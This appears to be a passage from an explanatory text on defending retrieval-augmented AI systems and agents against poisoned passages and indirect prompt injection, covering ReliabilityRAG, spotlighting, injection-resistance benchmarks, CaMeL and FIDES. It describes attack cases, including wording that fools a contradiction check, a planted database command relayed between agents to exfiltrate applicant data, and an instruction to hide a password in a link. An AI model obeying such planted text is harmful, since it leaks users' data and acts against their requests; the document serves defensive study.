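RobustRAG gives the tenth search result as much weight as the first. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes the information in the ranking, because search engine developers have spent decades making it hard for manipulators to reach the top. Their system, which three of RobustRAG's researchers helped develop, uses rank to choose between conflicting passages. It also gives the model whole passages instead of keywords for the final answer.

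ReliabilityRAG first has a language model answer the question from each passage separately, and drops any passage that produces "I don't know". A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, then compares every pair of answers. The system represents the passages as points in a graph and draws a line between any two whose answers conflict. It then finds the largest group of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set, and the language model answers the question from the passages in that group.

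Suppose the passages ranked first and fourth say that a shop accepts returns for 30 days, while those ranked second and third say 90 days. The passages within each pair agree, and the pairs are the same size. ReliabilityRAG chooses the first and fourth because that pair includes the top result.

The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten passages, one of them containing a planted command. RobustRAG used keyword aggregation.

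| | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Natural Questions: RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Natural Questions: ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, out of 100: ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, out of 100: RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, out of 100: ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

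ReliabilityRAG improves on RobustRAG most clearly in the quality of long answers, with or without an attack. With Mistral, its median time per question was 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for ordinary RAG, mostly because the model first has to answer from each passage.

Finding the largest consistent group becomes impractical with many passages, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added passage. For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues instead draw two at random, favouring high-ranked ones, and have the model answer from the pair. They do this 20 times and build the graph from the answers. With Mistral on RealtimeQA, a planted passage got into the final selection for 0.8% of questions when ranked last, 12% when ranked 25th and 61% when ranked first. When the planted passage was ranked first, the attack succeeded more often than it did against RobustRAG, which ignores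 rank.

### How much the contradiction check contributes

Shen and colleagues tested how well ReliabilityRAG works with a poor contradiction check by reversing the check's verdicts at random. Reversing half of them made the check no better than chance. With Mistral and the planted passage ranked last of ten, ReliabilityRAG still answered 51% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 12% for ordinary RAG and 60% with the check working normally. The researchers present this as evidence that the system tolerates errors in the check. The result also suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving the model fewer passages, since even a random selection will often leave out a single planted one.

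Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for ReliabilityRAG, but it is weaker than RobustRAG's. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the contradiction check makes few mistakes, the chance of selecting a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. The proof assumes that the mistakes are independent, but an attacker would look for wording that fools the check every time. For example, they found that the check rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A", where A is the right answer and B is the false one.

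With this wording, the sampling version included a first-ranked planted passage in its final selection for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when other passages supported it. This was the paper's only test of an attack designed to get past the defence, and it used one model and 100 questions.

A more dangerous passage might give the right answer and add a hostile instruction. It would not contradict the other passages when read alone, so it could join the selected group. The model would then read it alongside the honest passages, and the instruction could affect how the model treats them. RobustRAG avoids this when it reads each passage in a separate prompt. That separation would probably also have prevented the Slack AI leak, in which the model copied a key from one message into a link supplied by another.

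Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the contradiction graph to compare it with other filters. Their version removed 42% of honest passages, the most of any filter they tested, and took about 7.3 seconds per question on a computer without a graphics processor. Losing an honest passage matters most when no other passage contains the answer. Often another one does, which may be why Shen and colleagues still measured good accuracy. Kumar and Sahaym also list a later system, RADAR, which selects passages by a minimum cut, dividing a graph in two by breaking its weakest connections. Its evaluation reused RobustRAG's planted texts and, like those of the two earlier systems, did not include a false-positive rate for passages.

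### When few passages contain the answer

A majority vote can protect the right answer only if enough passages contain it. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 19% to 31% of the search results for their questions, or about two or three in ten, contained the correct answer word for word. Under the voting rule above, three right votes and no wrong ones can withstand one planted passage, but two may end in a tie.

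If only one document has the answer, a single planted passage can tie with it, and ReliabilityRAG would then follow whichever ranked higher. On the open web, an established site may well rank above a new page. In a private corpus, copying the question into the planted passage may be enough to rank it first. The experiments don't show how hard it is for a planted passage to reach the top, because Shen and colleagues placed it at each rank themselves. They had also reordered Google's results with a reranker, so the ranks in their tests reflected relevance more than the site's reputation.

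A company's return period or travel policy often appears in only one official document, so keeping that document in a folder that only the responsible staff can edit protects it better than voting does.

### When an answer needs several passages

Processing passages separately keeps InceptionRAG's two halves apart, but it also prevents the model from combining facts from legitimate passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to establish where the director was born, so the model may reply "I don't know" for both.

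Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer. They suggest breaking a harder question into parts and answering each part with RobustRAG. This could work for the question about the film director, though if the first answer were false, the second search would be about the wrong person.

Another option is to read passages in small groups. Groups of three removed the seven-point loss that decoding aggregation had caused with Mistral on RealtimeQA. But ten passages make only four such groups, and one planted passage can spoil its group, which gives an attacker control of one vote in four instead of one in ten. RobustRAG also forms groups from neighbouring search results, so two passages that belong together may still end up in different groups.

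### When the majority is hostile or mistaken

RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when an attacker controls five of ten passages. With four of ten passages planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues had replaced every honest passage that lacked the answer with a reworded one that contained it, so real search results would probably give lower figures. The planted passages also occupied the four lowest ranks.

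Neither system could withstand the original PoisonedRAG attack, in which nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. When planted passages are the majority, ReliabilityRAG is likely to treat the honest ones as contradictions and remove them. An operator could make a majority harder to obtain by giving one vote to each author instead of each passage. That would suit a company that knows who wrote its documents, but on the web one publisher can run many sites, as the Pravda network does.

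Honest sources can also form a mistaken majority. Suppose nine directories list a restaurant's old opening hours and its own website gives the new ones. A vote picks the old hours, and the contradiction graph removes the restaurant's page even if it ranks first, because rank only breaks ties. Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy does not count the old hours as a success, because they check answers against known correct ones. A user who doesn't know the correct hours would see only that the sources agreed.

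Some questions have no single right answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that when valid viewpoints conflict and none has a clear majority, their system keeps the one supported by the highest-ranked documents. They suggest that a future version could detect several large consistent groups of documents, then summarise each view or ask the user what they meant. Copilot presented both views when Alice's and Eve's sales reports conflicted, but stopped after Eve added her instructions.

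## CaMeL and FIDES: limiting what retrieved text can cause

A vote among passages can outweigh a false claim, but ReliabilityRAG can still let a hidden instruction through to the model. Developers have mostly dealt with hidden instructions by helping the model tell instructions from data. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and they limit what can happen as a result.

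### Marking retrieved text

The easiest measure is to mark retrieved text so the model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of doing this. A developer can put special symbols before and after the text, replace every space in it with an unusual character, or convert it into a code such as base64, a string of letters and digits that a capable model can still interpret. In each case, the developer also uses the system text to instruct the model not to obey anything marked this way.

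Researchers at Microsoft generated 1,000 documents containing a command to reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the command 50% to 60% of the time when summarising them. Telling the model to ignore commands in the document hardly helped. Putting symbols at both ends of the document cut the rate by about half, using the unusual character cut it to 3.1%, and encoding the document in base64 cut it to zero.

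These results come from 2023 models and one simple attack. An attacker who learns the closing symbol can write a fake one and put commands after it, and base64 made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests why marking works. In its tests on Google's Gemini, a marker every eight characters seemed to help more by breaking up the tokens of the hostile command than by showing the model where the text came from. That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that wording affects models more than tags do.

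### Training, and current success rates

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate injections and trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI used the same approach in training, these results are weaker evidence that Astra would resist unfamiliar kinds of attack.

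Another benchmark, which Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes, allows comparisons between companies. TechFeed reports that it has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this figure for most of the models. The last column gives the average rate in each developer's own test. Claude models were tested as a browser agent with extended thinking on and external safeguards off, and GPT models were tested against GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

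| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Developer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The two companies' tests are too different for the last column to show whether a Claude model is safer than a GPT model. Even within each company, the order of the models depends on the test. Luna was the most resistant GPT-5.6 model in OpenAI's test and the least resistant in Gray Swan's. Sonnet 5 did best of the four Claude models in the browser and worst on the other benchmark. A single rate is a poor guide to how a model would do in a particular product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that OpenAI's percentages are not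 the probability of a real breach.

Safeguards outside the model cut the rate at which attacks hijacked Opus 4.8 in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

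An injection's chance of success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 was still 57.1%. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular defence generally succeed much more often than the defence's first evaluation suggested.

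### Assuming that the model can be fooled

In his December 2025 comparison with SQL injection, David C argued that marking and training can't remove the risk, because a language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, the kind of flaw ConfusedPilot is named after, but he argues that they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. He advises against using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

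Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, similarly writes that a filter that catches 99% of attacks gets a failing grade in security, because attackers will search for the other 1%. Schneier agrees that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but sees great progress in specific cases. Recent figures support him, though a low success rate protects a single user better than a large company. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held for an email sent to 1,000 employees who all used the assistant, the attacker could expect about two successes.

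David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. One rule he cites is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. After retrieving a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what the company would let the stranger do. The rule is simple but strict, since it would stop the assistant from searching private files to answer that email.

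### CaMeL makes the plan first

In 2023, Willison proposed a less strict design called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives only the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's outputs by name, such as "summary 1", and never receives their contents.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, pointed out a gap in this pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan but can trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

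Their system, CaMeL, adds checks on the data:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Here the program finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step requires it to process untrusted text.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted if the notes do.
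4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a set of rules. One rule might let the assistant send email only to trusted addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

The attacker's address would fail the check in the fourth step. Bob's real address would also fail if nobody had approved it before, and the user would have to confirm it. Willison worries that users will tire of such requests, as Alice might with Bhatt and colleagues' requests for consent. Somebody also has to write and update the rules. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves say that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection.

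The protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that each ran CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that searched a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted command to send the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary, with the planted command, in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as the user's own, added an email to its plan and sent the data out.

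Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass untrusted data separately from instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel. The 0.2% is an average over many tasks, so an attacker who used the gap might succeed much more often. These tests ran CaMeL without rules about data, so they measured whether attacks changed the agents' plans, not whether such rules would have blocked the email.

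### FIDES gives every text two labels

CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, which is difficult when the next step depends on what a document contains. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. In the more detailed version, the first lists who may read the data and the second lists who could have written it. When the system combines two texts, x and y, it also combines their labels:

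readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x + y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

When two texts are combined, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Anyone who could have written either text could have influenced it, so combining a trusted text with an untrusted one gives an untrusted result.

FIDES can apply a rule to each label before the assistant acts. The trust rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced it. The secrecy rule lets the assistant send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

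With these rules alone, a single email from a stranger could block most of the assistant's later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the stored text to a tool without reading it, or send questions about it to a second model that has no tools. The developer can restrict the second model's reply to yes or no so that it can't contain a new instruction, though an attacker might still cause a wrong "yes".

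### One request through the labels

Suppose Ana asks her company's assistant for the password to a test server. The search retrieves her private note containing the password and a message that a stranger posted in a channel open to outside partners. Both go into the same prompt. The message contains an instruction for the model to put the password in a link to the stranger's website.

| Text | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
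|---|---|---|
| Ana's note | Ana | Ana |
| Stranger's message | everyone in the channel | the stranger |
| Answer based on both | Ana | Ana or the stranger |

The system can show Ana the answer because she is allowed to read both texts. It checks the link separately, since opening it sends its address to whoever runs the website. That person isn't allowed to read Ana's note, so the secrecy rule forbids the link. The trust rule also forbids it, because the stranger could have chosen it. The system removes the link, and the password stays inside the company. Ana may still see a false error message instead of the password if the model followed that part of the stranger's instructions.

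The main advantage over a filter is that the system doesn't have to recognise the message as hostile. But it would also remove a harmless link, such as one from a supplier to the server's manual, because the labels would be the same. Storing the supplier's link separately would show that it contained nothing from Ana's note, which would satisfy the secrecy rule but not the trust rule. The developer would have to decide whether the assistant may show links from outsiders at all.

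If the answer drew only on Ana's note and the link was one she had saved there, nothing untrusted would have influenced the answer. Costa and colleagues include a policy for such cases that lets private data leave, assuming the user intended it.

In its experiments, FIDES blocked outgoing messages that contained untrusted links but treated answers on the user's screen as harmless. A workplace assistant would need to check those answers too, including any images, because EchoLeak sent data out as soon as the browser displayed the answer. FIDES also tracks only data that goes directly into an action, so an outsider who could see which actions the assistant took might still infer something about the data.

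### What the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. Against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, 152 attack attempts succeeded. With the rules on, none did, even when the agent could not hide text from the model. The rules therefore provide the security, and hiding untrusted text lets the agent complete more tasks while following them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o.

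| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, with rules | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings with equal weight, the ordinary agent without rules completed 84% of tasks, and FIDES with rules completed 61%. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3%, but that compares the two agents with the rules switched off. Stronger models should reduce the drop in completed tasks somewhat, since FIDES did better with o1 than with GPT-4o, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same trend for their version of CaMeL.

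Some of the loss will remain no matter how good the model is, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. The rules are meant to stop untrusted text from causing a payment, so they block genuine bills as well as forged ones. Asking the user for approval could let genuine bills through, but the user would then have to notice the forged ones.

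The perfect security score also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where hostile text could appear. A company would have to work out which fields are unsafe, and it could easily trust a field like bunq's payment description because it came from the bank's own database.

### Use in products

A system that only answers questions needs fewer of these rules, because it takes few actions. Its developer can give it no tools and display answers as plain text, without links or images. This is less convenient for users, but it blocks the methods that the Slack AI and EchoLeak attacks used to leak data. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers that recommends a similar trade-off, in which developers deliberately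 prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft developed FIDES and uses spotlighting together with Prompt Shields, a detection tool. Microsoft has published a tutorial on FIDES, but there is no clear public evidence that Copilot or any other widely used assistant runs on FIDES or CaMeL. The loss of completed tasks probably discourages adoption, as does the work of labelling a company's existing documents.

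### A false passage stays false

Neither design checks whether a passage is true. In one AgentDojo attack, planted text makes the assistant tell the user that a certain place is incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit. Costa and colleagues didn't count this as a successful injection, because it neither changed the agent's actions nor leaked anything. But a hotel that planted such text to get recommendations would have achieved its goal. PoisonedRAG's false answers would also get through, since the model only has to repeat them to the user.

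A false claim can also cause an action if the rules let untrusted text supply a yes-or-no answer. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the assistant to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The second model reads the reviews and replies "true", and the assistant makes the booking. An attacker who planted a false rating above 4 would trigger the same booking without writing any instruction.

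The labels at least show that an answer depends on untrusted text, so an assistant could warn the user. A stricter system could answer only from trusted sources. That would work for questions about a shop's return policy, but an AI search service would lose most of the web. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that such a restriction could make an assistant much less useful.
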